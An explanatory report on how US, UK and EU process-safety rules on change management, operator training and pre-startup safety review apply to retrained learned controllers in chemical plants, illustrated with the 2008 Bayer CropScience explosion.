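# Pre-startup safety review and operator retraining for learned controllers in process plants

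## Learned controllers and what must happen before a changed process starts

A pre-startup safety review (PSSR) is a check that a new or significantly modified chemical process is ready before hazardous chemicals enter it. A US regulation, the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard (29 CFR 1910.119), requires this review at plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. It also requires those plants to assess changes before making them and to train the people whose work the changes affect.

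A learned controller is software that adjusts valves or setpoints using a rule fitted to data or found by trial in simulation, rather than one written by an engineer. Some refineries and chemical plants now use them. Retraining a controller may change its behaviour, so the control room operator has to know what to expect from each new version, but the engineers can only partly describe the new behaviour.

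### The layers of plant control

At the bottom of a plant's control system are the basic loops. A loop joins one sensor to one valve through a small calculation. A level loop, for instance, compares the liquid level in a vessel with its target, the setpoint, and opens or closes the outlet valve to shrink the gap. The usual calculation is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_I\int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

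Here $e$ is the gap between measurement and setpoint, and $u$ is the signal to the valve. The three constants weight the present gap, the gap accumulated over time, and the gap's rate of change. Tuning a loop means choosing these constants.

Supervisory control chooses the setpoints for the loops below it. Its standard tool is model predictive control. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as using a mathematical model to predict the process over a time window, then computing the moves that best serve an objective within given constraints. Many plants add an economic optimiser on top. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) notes that each layer works on its own timescale and on its own part of the plant. Most of this runs on, or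 through, the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers and operator screens.

An interlock is an automatic safeguard that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a limit is reached. The British safety regulator, HSE, asks in its guidance that interlocks be sufficiently independent of the control system that one fault cannot disable both. HSE also notes that a control system with no safety function of its own can still raise the risk, which matters for any new controller. Failures of the control system may push the process towards its limits more often, so the interlocks have to act more often, and any of them may fail when needed.

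The board operator runs the unit from the control room, watches the alarms, and takes over when automatic control does badly. Where safety depends on the operator acting, HSE assumes a failure about one time in ten in a typical well-designed system. HSE thinks the best achievable rate is one in a hundred, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The plant's protection therefore depends partly on what operators know about the controller, and their response is already not very reliable.

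### Where a learned controller sits, and its main forms

A learned controller can replace a basic loop and move valves itself, or it can work one level up and write setpoints for conventional loops. It may run in advisory mode, where it recommends moves and a person decides whether to make them, or in closed loop, where it makes them itself.

One form of learned controller is a policy found by reinforcement learning. A policy maps the state of the plant, such as its temperatures, pressures and flows, to control moves, such as valve positions. Engineers have software try moves in a simulator, score the results with penalties for, say, off-specification product and steam use, and adjust the policy over many trials until the total penalty is low. Bloor, Mowbray and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, caution that the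 standard method does not by itself guarantee that the process will be stable or settle exactly on its setpoint, both of which control engineers expect from a conventional design.

Another form is a neural network that writes setpoints. It is often trained by reinforcement learning too, so the two categories overlap, but here conventional control loops still operate the valves. Travis Legrande of Big West Oil and Mitchell McCloud of the vendor Imubit describe a case in the trade magazine PTQ (2025). At Big West's refinery in Utah, engineers fitted one neural network to years of plant history to serve as a simulator, then trained a controller in it over hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. The controller adjusts two variables on a distillation tower, the reboiler duty and the temperature of the returning reflux, and the company credits it with 2% more throughput. Because the simulator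 was itself learned from plant history, any error it makes where that history is sparse becomes an error in the controller.

In a predictive controller with a learned model, only the prediction comes from data. Engineers still write the objective and the constraints, which anyone can read, so the controller is easier to explain than a learned policy alone. However, a constraint on the next hour's pressure is only as reliable as the model's forecast of that pressure.

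In 2026, learned controllers are in established use at some plants but uncommon overall, and most of the figures come from the technology's vendors. *AI Platform for Industrial Coordinated Operating Strategies* (Tan, 2026) counts more than 100 closed-loop applications for Imubit alone, with setpoints written minute by minute. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with the supplier's support, reports that a reinforcement-learning policy has run a column at ENEOS Materials in Japan for over four years. Several such policies directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia, but they were still under evaluation when Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reported them. Use at other sites is more limited. Honeywell's AI control-room system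 at Borouge's Ruwais complex was a live proof of concept in June, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). Evonik said in November that its models recommend operating points for separating 1-butene at Marl and Antwerp, and that the operator makes the final decision.

Published research documents fewer deployments than vendors report. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies of real deployment in its field, and most work was still confined to simulation. A plant installing its first learned controller therefore has little independent evidence to use.

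### An invented example

The running example is an invented plant in which a distillation column separates a light, flammable hydrocarbon from a heavier one. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom. A condenser at the top turns vapour back into liquid, and part of that liquid, called the reflux, returns to the column. A learned controller, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, adjusts the steam and reflux valves in closed loop.

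Separate, conventional logic enforces hard limits, which are fixed bounds on how far each valve can move. An interlock shuts off the steam if the pressure gets too high. If the operator switches off the learned controller, the column returns to its fallback mode of two ordinary PID loops.

Engineers retrain the controller every quarter. Five crews of four board operators run the control room around the clock, and any operator may sit at the column's console. Each update therefore means briefing all 20 operators, or 80 individual briefings a year, and the crews are never all on site at once.

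### Updates, and why a small one can matter

An update is any change that can alter what a learned controller does. On the example column it could be any of these:

- retraining, on newer plant data or in a revised simulator
- a new objective, such as a heavier penalty on steam after a price rise
- new limits, such as a wider permitted range for the reflux valve
- new inputs, such as readings from an added analyser
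- new software underneath the controller, even if nobody retrains it

A learned controller may need retraining because equipment fouls and ages, operating regimes change, and old data stop representing the plant, as Himmel and colleagues point out. Tan cites a new feedstock as another reason to retrain. A plant change does not always require retraining, though. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a presentation by the supplier, reports no model change or tuning for the ENEOS column, despite a plant modification in the second year of operation.

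Retuning a conventional loop is a useful comparison for retraining a learned controller. If an engineer raises the proportional gain $K_p$ of a level loop from 2 to 2.4, a level error of 5% that used to contribute 10% of valve travel now contributes 12%. The contribution is 20% larger for every size of error, in normal operation or during an upset, until the valve reaches its stop. With a reasonable model of the vessel, the engineer can also calculate how much closer the change brings the loop to oscillating. These calculations are less accurate where the process is strongly nonlinear or loops interact, but the controller has only three tuning parameters, and the effect of each is well understood.

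Retraining a neural network changes many parameters at once, and an engineer cannot look up what any of them means. The training data constrain the network's outputs where data are plentiful, which for a distillation column means normal operation. In other conditions, many different networks fit the data equally well. On the example column, the old and new versions might make nearly identical moves for weeks. If the condenser then lost cooling water, the new version might raise reflux first, whereas the old one would have cut steam at once. An operator used to the old response could mistake the new one for a fault, or wait for a steam cut that comes late.

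Machine-learning researchers have measured something close to this, called predictive churn, which is the share of cases on which two successive versions of a model give different answers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows how much churn can vary for the same one-point gain in accuracy. Suppose the old version is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%. At best, the new version keeps every correct answer and fixes errors in 1% of cases, so 1% of answers change. At worst, it fixes all the old version's errors, which are 10% of cases, but makes new errors on another 9%, so 19% of answers change.

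*Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) reports that even retraining the same network on the same data, with only the random starting values and the order of examples changed, can produce quite different individual predictions at similar accuracy. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), which used standard image datasets, concludes that accuracy on a test set does not reveal how much churn, or change in individual predictions, has occurred, so someone has to measure it separately.

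These studies concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Their percentages do not transfer to a column, where the size of a valve move matters more than the number of disagreements. As with classifiers, though, a controller's good average score does not show which cases changed. A controller also acts on the process it measures, so a slightly different first move takes the column to a slightly different state, where the next move may differ again. Feedback may shrink or enlarge the difference.

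Engineers can reduce churn by training a new model partly on the outputs of the old one. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) got strong results at low churn this way in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*. Some reinforcement-learning methods similarly limit how much a policy can change in one training step. But Devarakonda and colleagues explain that in one widely used method of this kind, the limit applies on average and not in every state. The policy can therefore change a lot in a rare upset without exceeding the limit, because a rare upset barely affects the average.

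### The duties, and their order in time

The first step is management of change (MOC), the written procedure a plant uses to assess, authorise and communicate a change before making it. *Introduction to Management of Change*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the sequence. Someone files a request, qualified people who are normally independent of that person look for new or increased hazards, and a designated approver, often outside the review team, authorises, amends or rejects the request. The procedure does not cover replacement in kind, meaning a like-for-like swap. In principle, it applies to software. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, the federal workplace regulator's advice on its own standard, lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes.

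Process safety information (PSI) is the plant's required written record of its chemicals, technology, equipment and safe limits. MOC reviewers work from the existing record when they assess a change. If the change makes part of it inaccurate, someone has to correct it. OSHA says its users include the people who write training programmes and operating procedures and the team that carries out the pre-startup review, so an uncorrected error affects all of their work.

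The plant trains operators after it has settled what is changing and revised the procedures, and it must finish the training before the change takes effect. OSHA asks that affected employees understand how the change affects their own tasks, and recommends simulated control panels where operators can practise returning the process to normal after an upset. For the example column, all 20 board operators need to know what the new version will do with the two valves, when to distrust it, and how to switch back to the PID loops.

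The PSSR is the last step, immediately before startup. Reviewers confirm that the hazard assessment, the revised documents and the training exist and match what the engineers have installed. AIChE allows a plant to defer certain follow-up items until after startup, provided that it sorts them beforehand and tracks each one to completion. The plant cannot defer informing or training the people affected.

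This order depends on there being a distinct startup. When a plant shuts down a column to replace its trays, everyone can anticipate the startup. But a retrained controller can go live on a running column in the time it takes to load a file, with hazardous chemicals already inside, and there is no stopping point unless the plant deliberately creates one. OSHA still says that operating personnel must learn of changed procedures before the change is made, whether or not there is a shutdown.

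OSHA also advises that, where computers control the process, operating instructions describe the software's logic, since it may not otherwise be apparent to the operator. A page would be enough for the column's two PID loops. For the learned controller, the engineers can write down its inputs, its objective, its hard limits and how it behaved in the cases they tried, but not the rule it follows in a form that an operator could use at the console.

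## Deciding which legal duties an update triggers

The plant first has to check whether the PSM standard covers the process. The standard sets out the duties to manage the change, train people and hold a PSSR in separate paragraphs, each with its own trigger, so an update can trigger one duty without the others.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the standard covers any process with a listed chemical at or above a threshold quantity. It also covers processes with 10,000 pounds or more of certain flammable gases or liquids in one location, with a few exceptions, such as some fuel that the plant burns itself. Connected vessels count as a single process, so the hydrocarbon in the example column is added to the contents of the drums and exchangers piped to it. We assume the total is well above 10,000 pounds.

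OSHA's inspectors use an enforcement directive, CPL 02-01-065, in force since January 2024. Alaska's workplace safety agency, AKOSH (2024), adopted it that March and published the text. In the directive, OSHA says that the likelihood of a release does not affect coverage. It also says, in answer to a question about equipment maintenance, that the standard covers ordinary process control systems if they can affect the process. This makes it hard to argue that a learned controller is outside the standard because it is only optimisation software.

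### Training and the PSSR have different triggers

Almost every update has to go through management of change (MOC). Paragraph (l)(1) applies to changes in process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, other than replacements in kind, and software revisions count as equipment changes. Before making the change, the plant has to address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it.

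Paragraph (l)(3) requires the plant, before startup, to inform and train the employees who operate the process and any maintenance and contract employees whose job tasks the change will affect. This training duty applies even if none of the plant's safety documents change.

The pre-startup safety review (PSSR) duty in paragraph (i)(1) applies to new facilities, and to modified ones when the modification is "significant enough to require a change in the process safety information".

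Suppose engineers retrain the controller on last quarter's data without changing its inputs, outputs or hard limits. The PSI must include the process chemistry, maximum inventory, safe limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, piping and instrument diagrams, relief system design, and safety systems such as interlocks. Retraining would normally change none of these, so it would not require a PSSR. But if the new version responds differently when cooling water fails, the board operator's job in that upset has changed, and the plant must provide training. AIChE's *Pre-startup Safety Review (PSSR)*, a sample procedure for an imaginary company, likewise requires MOC but not a PSSR for modifications too slight to change the PSI.

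The rule's history indicates that even a small modification triggers the review if the PSI has to change, despite the word "significant" in the rule. OSHA's 1990 proposal did not contain the word and required a review whenever a modification changed the PSI. A few commenters, including the American Paper Institute and ARCO Chemical, objected that minor modifications did not need a review and asked OSHA to add "significant". In the preamble (the official explanation that accompanies a final rule) to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA said it had never meant to require a review for every slight modification, only for those significant enough to change the PSI. It called the new wording a minor editorial change.

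Congress had also left OSHA little room to set a high threshold for these reviews. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, it directed the agency to require pre-startup reviews of "all newly installed or modified equipment", a broader requirement than the rule OSHA wrote.

The threshold for a PSSR can be low. In an example from the directive that AKOSH adopted, a plant adds a spare pump in parallel with an existing one. Few engineers would call this a major modification, but OSHA requires a PSSR because the new suction and discharge piping has to appear on the piping and instrument diagrams, which are part of the PSI.

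### When retraining changes the PSI after all

The PSI must also include an evaluation of the consequences of deviations, such as the column's pressure rising above its safe limit. The engineers who wrote that evaluation may have assumed that the controller cuts steam as soon as cooling water fails. If the new version raises reflux first, the pressure may rise faster or further than they assumed. They then have to correct the evaluation, which changes the PSI and triggers a PSSR, even though the equipment and limits have not changed.

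What the plant chooses to file as PSI can also affect whether an update triggers a PSSR. According to the directive, OSHA allows employers to include loop diagrams, flow charts and narrative descriptions of control systems in the PSI, but does not accept these as a substitute for written operating procedures. A plant that files a detailed description of the learned controller's behaviour will probably have to revise it after most retrainings, and each revision supports the case for a PSSR. A plant that files no description can more easily argue that its PSI has not changed.

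This gives plants an incentive to write down less about a controller that is already hard to describe. A plant can remove that incentive by specifying in its MOC procedure which kinds of update get a review, regardless of what the PSI contains. The standard sets a minimum and does not prevent a plant from reviewing more.

### Whom the plant has to train

The 1990 proposal referred to "employees involved in the process", and some commenters asked OSHA to confirm that this meant operators only. OSHA refused because maintenance or contract workers who did not know about a change might cause an incident by doing their jobs as they had before.

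Updating a learned controller can easily change how a routine maintenance job affects the process. An instrument technician on the example column may be used to taking a temperature transmitter out of service for an hour to calibrate it, because the old version ignored that reading. If the new version uses the reading as an input, the same calibration could make the controller move the steam valve. The technician needs to know that the controller now uses the transmitter, but does not need the operators' full briefing.

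Paragraph (l)(3) makes no exception for people who are off shift when an update goes live, so the plant has to train all 20 of the example column's board operators beforehand.

A plant might also cut a control room position because the learned controller has taken over some of the work. Under OSHA's directive, staffing changes that affect a covered process need MOC in their own right, and the plant may have to rewrite its procedures so that fewer people can still handle an upset.

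### Initial and refresher training

Paragraph (g) adds training duties that apply even if nothing changes. Before operators work on a process, the employer must train each of them in an overview of the process and in its operating procedures. The employer must provide refresher training at least every three years, or more often if necessary, and must consult the operators on how often. The employer must also confirm that each operator has understood the training, and record who received it, when, and how their understanding was checked. Under the directive that AKOSH adopted, the employer can choose how to check, such as by a written test or a demonstration on the job.

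OSHA does not count training on a change as refresher training, so an operator on the example column who attends 12 quarterly briefings in three years is still due a refresher at the end of that period. New operators' initial training has to match the controller version in service when they start, and the training material may be only weeks old.

Paragraph (g)(3) requires proof that operators understood "the training required by this paragraph". Read literally, that means initial and refresher training, not training in a change under paragraph (l)(3), so a plant could argue that an attendance sheet is enough for an update. That argument is weak in practice, because if the update alters the operating procedures, paragraph (g) already requires operators to understand the current version, and after an incident the sheet would show only that the operator attended. It is simpler to keep proof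 of understanding for every briefing.

### What counts as startup when the plant keeps running

Training in a change must be complete by startup. The standard does not define "startup", so it is unclear when training is due for a controller that goes live while the column is running.

On a narrow reading, startup means bringing a process, or part of one, into operation from a standstill. Much of the standard fits this reading. The PSSR has to confirm that everything is ready "prior to the introduction of highly hazardous chemicals to a process". The operating phases that need written procedures include "initial startup" and startup after a turnaround (a planned maintenance shutdown) or an emergency shutdown. OSHA (2023) explained in a letter to a training company that "initial startup" means the startup of a new facility or new equipment when hazardous chemicals enter for the first time.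 Loading a new file while a column is running is not a startup in any of these senses.

The drafting history gives the narrow reading some support. The 1990 proposal would have required training as early as practicable before the "implementation" of a change. Several commenters preferred "prior to start-up", to make clear that training didn't have to come before the plant made the change. OSHA agreed that training had to be complete before startup, but not necessarily before implementation. An employer could argue that OSHA considered tying the duty to the moment of the change and decided against it.

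If the example column shuts down only once every five years, its quarterly updates would put about 20 versions into service between startups. The problem with the narrow reading is that the plant could wait until the next shutdown to train operators on any of them, by which time most would have been replaced.

On a broad reading, the affected part of the process counts as starting up when the new version of the controller makes its first move in closed loop. The final rule requires training "prior to start-up of the process or affected part of the process", so a part can start up while the rest keeps running. The standard also defines a process as an activity involving a hazardous chemical, and automatically controlling a column full of hydrocarbon is arguably part of such an activity.

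The switch from "implementation" to "start-up" is also compatible with this reading. For most changes in 1992, implementation meant building something. A crew might weld in a new line weeks before anything flowed through it, and the welding did not need to wait until every operator had been trained. The software equivalent is loading the new version onto the control computers and leaving it inactive. Startup then comes when someone gives it control of the valves. OSHA's nonbinding advice that operators learn of changed procedures before the change also fits the broad reading.

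The main objection to the broad reading is that it stretches a word with a settled meaning in plant operations. It is stronger for the PSSR than for training, because paragraph (i)(2) refers specifically to the introduction of hazardous chemicals. Chemicals enter new piping when a plant adds a spare pump, but they are already present when it loads a new controller. However, only the timing of the review depends on that phrase. The duty to hold a review comes from paragraph (i)(1) and depends on the PSI, so an update that changes the PSI still appears to need one, and the only useful time for it is before the new version takes control.

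For training, the broad reading is better. OSHA wanted to protect people from working as before in a process that had changed, and the narrow reading would remove that protection for the changes that take effect fastest. The broad reading is also easy to follow, since the old version can keep running the column until the briefings are finished. But neither the directive nor the 2023 letter settles the question, and OSHA states in the letter that its explanations are not official definitions.

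It is less clear how far the "affected part" extends. At a minimum, it is the column and its two valves. But if the column shares a steam supply with a neighbouring unit, and the new version draws more steam during an upset, that unit's operators would see their steam pressure fall and would have to respond. The safest approach is to start from the people whose tasks change, not from the column's boundary on a drawing.

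### The triggers applied to four updates

The table below shows how these duties apply to four controller updates on the example column, all of which need MOC. It uses the broad reading of startup, so "before going live" means before the new version first moves a valve in closed loop. The weights are the neural network's internal parameters. A behaviour comparison runs the old and new versions on the same situations and records where their actions differ.

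| Update | Training before going live, paragraph (l)(3) | PSSR, paragraph (i) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights, same hard limits | Yes, unless a behaviour comparison gives good grounds to think that nobody's task changes | No, unless the PSI relies on the old behaviour, for instance in the evaluation of deviations |
| Wider hard limits: the reflux valve may open to 90% instead of 80% | Yes. A valve position that used to suggest a fault may now be normal | Yes, if the PSI lists the hard limits as a safeguard, or if the extra flow alters a safe limit or the evaluation of deviations |
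| New manipulated valve: the controller takes over the condenser's cooling water | Yes, for board operators and for field and maintenance staff who work on that valve | Yes. The piping and instrument diagrams change |
| Software patch, no retraining | Only if it changes someone's task, for instance through different moves or a new screen | No, unless it changes something in the PSI |

The hard limits are the most debatable entry. They restrict the valve, whereas the safe limits in the PSI restrict the process's temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions. An employer could argue that opening the reflux valve to 90% changes nothing in the PSI if the flow stays well inside its safe limit. That argument is hard to sustain if the plant relies on the hard limits to contain a controller whose behaviour it cannot fully predict, because the limits are then working as a safety system, and safety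 systems belong in the PSI.

The patch looks like the least serious of the four updates. It is also the one a plant is most likely to install without checking, because nobody intended to change the controller's behaviour. A supplier's assurance that the moves are the same is useful, but comparing the controller's behaviour before and after the patch gives better evidence.

None of these updates requires a full process hazard analysis, the systematic study of what could go wrong in a process. OSHA requires a new analysis before startup only for new facilities. For a modified facility, the directive that AKOSH adopted calls for the employer to evaluate how the change affects safety and health as part of MOC.

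The table's answers are interpretations. The directive's answers on training, PSSRs and MOC do not mention learned controllers, and OSHA does not appear to have published guidance on them elsewhere. The directive creates no duties beyond those in the standard, and it lets inspectors use their judgement. A plant that wants a firmer answer can write to OSHA for an interpretation, as the training company did in 2023.

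### The parallel EPA duties

Many of the same plants also come under the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Risk Management Program, 40 CFR Part 68, which is meant to prevent chemical releases that would harm the public or the environment. For Program 3 processes, the tier with the fullest prevention duties, section 68.71 covers training, 68.75 MOC and 68.77 the pre-startup review.

These sections closely follow OSHA's. Section 68.77, which J. J. Keller Compliance Network (2024) reproduces, uses "stationary sources" for OSHA's "facilities" and "regulated substances" for OSHA's "highly hazardous chemicals". The test is again whether the modification is significant enough to change the PSI. The answers in the table should therefore also apply to a process that both agencies cover. The two lists of chemicals and thresholds differ, though, so a plant has to check coverage under each.

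In February 2026 EPA proposed to rescind or modify several changes it made to the programme in 2024. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) covers topics ranging from third-party audits to emergency exercises, including PSI but not training, MOC or the pre-startup review. Since the review depends on whether the PSI changes, changing what the PSI must contain could alter which updates need a review. EPA took comments until April 10, 2026. The final rule may differ from the proposal, so a plant should work from the current text of Part 68.

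OSHA may also revise its own standard. In June 2023, it described that rulemaking as still in the pre-rule stage, before any formal proposal.

### California, the United Kingdom and the European Union

California has a process safety rule for petroleum refineries, section 5189.1 of Title 8 of its regulations, in force since 2017. It would cover the example column only if that column were in a refinery. Like the federal standard, the rule requires a PSSR for modifications that change the PSI. It also requires one after turnaround work. The state's programme for preventing accidental releases, CalARP, has its own refinery tier, Program 4. Training slides by Turner (2023) cover MOC and PSSRs under both Program 4 and Program 3, so a refinery may have to satisfy two sets of state requirements for one update.

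In the UK, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015 apply to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. The company running the site must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and its safety management system must cover training needs and the planning of modifications. Upper-tier sites, which hold the largest quantities, must also review their safety report before any modification that could have significant consequences for major accident hazards. COMAH has no separately named pre-startup safety review and does not make startup the deadline for training, so it matters much less whether the column was shut down for the update. A British plant could not justify leaving its operators untrained on the grounds that the column had kept running.

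Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on the AI system and its use, not on the chemicals. Companies that use a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The example column's controller is probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical manufacturing in general. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside assessment. The column has an independent interlock, so its controller has no safety function. However, the Act's definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure would endanger people, so the controller could arguably still qualify.

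Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the applicable date depends on which version of the Act is in force. Since February 2025, any company using an AI system, high-risk or not, has had to take measures to give the staff who operate it a sufficient understanding of AI. The Commission's proposal would replace this requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training.

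## The Bayer CropScience explosion: a new control system started without adequate review or training

On August 28, 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, while operators were restarting a unit covered by the PSM standard. The company had just replaced the unit's control system. Two workers died. Six volunteer firefighters and two railway workers reported symptoms of chemical exposure, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to shelter indoors for over three hours.

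The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011). The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but does not issue fines. The new control system was a conventional distributed control system (DCS) with no learned controller.

### How the restart led to the explosion

The unit made the insecticide methomyl dissolved in a solvent. Adding a second solvent made the methomyl crystallise, and centrifuges separated the crystals from the liquid. The plant then distilled the liquid to recover the solvents, leaving a residue with up to about 22% methomyl. This residue went to the residue treater, the 4,500-gallon tank that later exploded. Heat broke down the methomyl there so that the plant could burn the remaining liquid as boiler fuel.

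Methomyl gives off heat and gas as it breaks down. It breaks down almost as soon as it enters a large volume of solvent at about 135 °C. It accumulates in a cold vessel, and much of it can break down at once if the contents then warm up. The written procedure therefore required operators to put in clean solvent, circulate it and heat it before feeding in any residue. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was low enough and the solvent was circulating.

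Bayer had shut the unit down to replace the corroded treater and to replace a Honeywell control system with a Siemens one. Managers had set no deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were running low. The crew started the unit before all the equipment was ready and skipped the treater's solvent run, a trial that would have filled the vessel with solvent alone, heated it, and tested its instruments.

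A valve missing from one line then let in too much of the first solvent, and a broken cooling-water valve made the excess worse while operators were struggling to tune the new control loops. The two solvents were out of balance, so the methomyl stayed dissolved. When the crew opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the reactor was not making methomyl. Four laboratory samples taken over two days showed that it was, but nobody acted on them. The residue going to the treater contained up to 40% methomyl.

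At about 4 a.m. on August 28, a board operator opened the feed valve to the nearly empty, unheated treater. The temperature and circulation interlocks were both in bypass. The night crew did not mention the feed at the 6 a.m. shift change. That evening an operator started the circulation pump, and the temperature began to rise. The board operator thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the chemicals.

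The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The board operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault on the old vessel, and sent two colleagues to check. The treater exploded at 10:33 p.m. as they approached it. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984, stood about 70 feet away. Debris hit the tank's steel shield, but the tank survived.

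### What the pre-startup reviews missed

Bayer held a PSSR for the new vessel and another for the new control system, but the Board judged both inadequate. Its interviews with staff indicated that neither operators nor other specialists were directly involved in the limited review work.

The team recorded its review of the vessel on an eight-page checklist, ticking "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each item, with space for comments at the bottom of the page. It ticked "yes" for the item on whether operating procedures adequately covered the change, although nobody had revised the procedures for the new control system. Operators were using an unapproved draft, watermarked November 2007, that was essentially the same as the version approved in 2006. About 400 of its more than 1,000 pages explained how to run the unit, using the old Honeywell system.

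Anyone who had looked up a startup step and tried to follow it on the new screens would probably have noticed the problem. But a tick records only the reviewer's conclusion, and this item did not require the reviewer to try a step or cite a page. (The section on carrying out the review gives a checklist that asks for such evidence.)

In the control system's review, the team marked equipment checks as complete when they were not. The team did not catch the missing valve or the broken one, which the Board found had directly contributed to the excess methomyl. Project engineers had also not verified that critical control and indication circuits worked. A contractor had bypassed the treater's circulation interlock during the changeover and left it bypassed. In its causal analysis, the Board attributes that bypass partly to a PSSR that did not ensure the safety systems were ready.

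The team did recognize that the startup might lack technical support. It answered "no" when asked whether coverage was adequate and named two people to address the problem, but it set no due date, and the startup went ahead. On the night of the explosion, the unit's technical adviser had already gone home after a ten-hour day, and the night shift had no adviser of its own. The operators could telephone for help, but nobody with deep knowledge of the unit was in the control room to question the empty centrifuges. Somebody needed the authority to hold the startup until the item was closed. A better checklist would not have solved the problem, because the reviewers had already found the gap.

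The vessel's checklist also did not list the methyl isocyanate monitor as required for startup. The monitor had been malfunctioning since May. After the explosion, Bayer's emergency staff assumed that it was working and would warn them of a leak.

### Why managers thought the operators were ready

The same operators ran two units from one control room. In 2007, Bayer had moved the other unit, which made the insecticide Larvin, to the Siemens system. Before that startup, operators attended four formal training sessions and practised on a simulator, and they had support during the startup. By spring 2008 they were proficient with the system on the Larvin unit.

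Managers therefore decided that operators did not need comprehensive training for the methomyl unit. They had some grounds for this, because the people, the room and the supplier were the same and operators had helped design the new displays. But the operators had learned the Siemens system on Larvin, a process that was easier to control, and did not yet know how the methomyl process would look and respond on the new screens.

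The operators' training was minimal and covered only a few specific processes. Managers gave them time to practice at the new console but did not require it, and each operator decided how much practice was enough. Many operators and other key staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week before the startup, which must have left little energy for optional practice. The Board could not determine whether fatigue contributed to the accident.

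Operators needed to know some very simple things, such as how to read vessel levels on the new system. The old system showed the level as a percentage, but the new one, by one operator's account, showed it in gallons. For a 4,500-gallon vessel, a familiar reading of 50% would become 2,250 gallons. Operators taped paper conversion sheets to the console, but some sheets had not been made when the unit started.

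The figure for the solvent ratio had also changed, and this mattered more because a wrong ratio kept the methomyl dissolved. One operator told investigators that at first "we were pretty much guessing". The Board concluded that with comprehensive training, operators might have recognised the problem in the solvent system much sooner.

The new screens also slowed the work. Operators could change several variables at once on the old system, but the new one allowed only one change at a time, by mouse. They needed at least three of the five process screens to run some equipment. Operators had asked for overview screens showing several pieces of equipment together, but these were not ready for the August startup.

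The Board later recommended an independent study of the site's control rooms, covering screens, fatigue and training. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, Bayer commissioned the study and reported acting on all of the study's recommendations, and the Board closed its own recommendation in April 2013.

### How much the review and training failures contributed

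The most direct cause was feeding concentrated residue into a cold, nearly empty vessel, which a working temperature interlock would have prevented. *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's news release for its final report, calls the deliberate override of the interlock system "a principal cause". The report's summary attributes the runaway reaction to departures from the startup procedure, including bypassed safety devices, and treats the inadequate pre-startup safety review and training as contributing factors. The report's numbered list of causes puts the review and training first, but nothing in the report indicates that the list is a ranking.

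Some operators were already in the habit of bypassing the temperature interlock before the new control system was installed. Several operators said the treater's heater could reach only about 130 °C, short of the 135 °C the interlock required. Some of them therefore bypassed the interlock when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees below the operating temperature, opened the feed valve by hand, and let the heat of the reaction make up the difference. This had worked because the vessel already held plenty of hot solvent, but in August 2008 it held almost none, and the feed was nearly twice as concentrated as usual.

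Training on the Siemens screens alone would probably not have ended this habit. Bayer's 2005 hazard analysis did not address it either, because the team assumed the interlocks would be active. The workaround never went through management of change (MOC) review, according to the Board's *In Preliminary Findings, CSB Investigators Report Bayer CropScience Explosion Was Caused by Runaway Chemical Reaction* (2009).

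It is unclear how much managers knew. The final report describes them as unaware that some operators bypassed critical interlocks, but the Board's investigations manager said in the news release that managers had known about earlier bypassing. At least some supervisors must have known about overrides, because they commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could override troublesome safeguards.

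Better review and training could still have interrupted the sequence of events at several points. A field check before startup might have found the missing valve and the broken one. Operators who knew what the solvent ratio should be might have corrected it before methomyl built up in the residue. A check of every interlock would have revealed the one the contractor had left in bypass. It is impossible to say whether any one of these alone would have prevented the explosion.

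The Board also compared ten of its investigations and found deficient hazard analyses in nine, deficient MOC in eight, and a deficient PSSR in only three, including this one. These are all accidents that the Board chose to investigate, so the counts cannot show how often a poor review leads to harm. But they suggest that a plant should not expect the PSSR to make up for weak hazard analysis.

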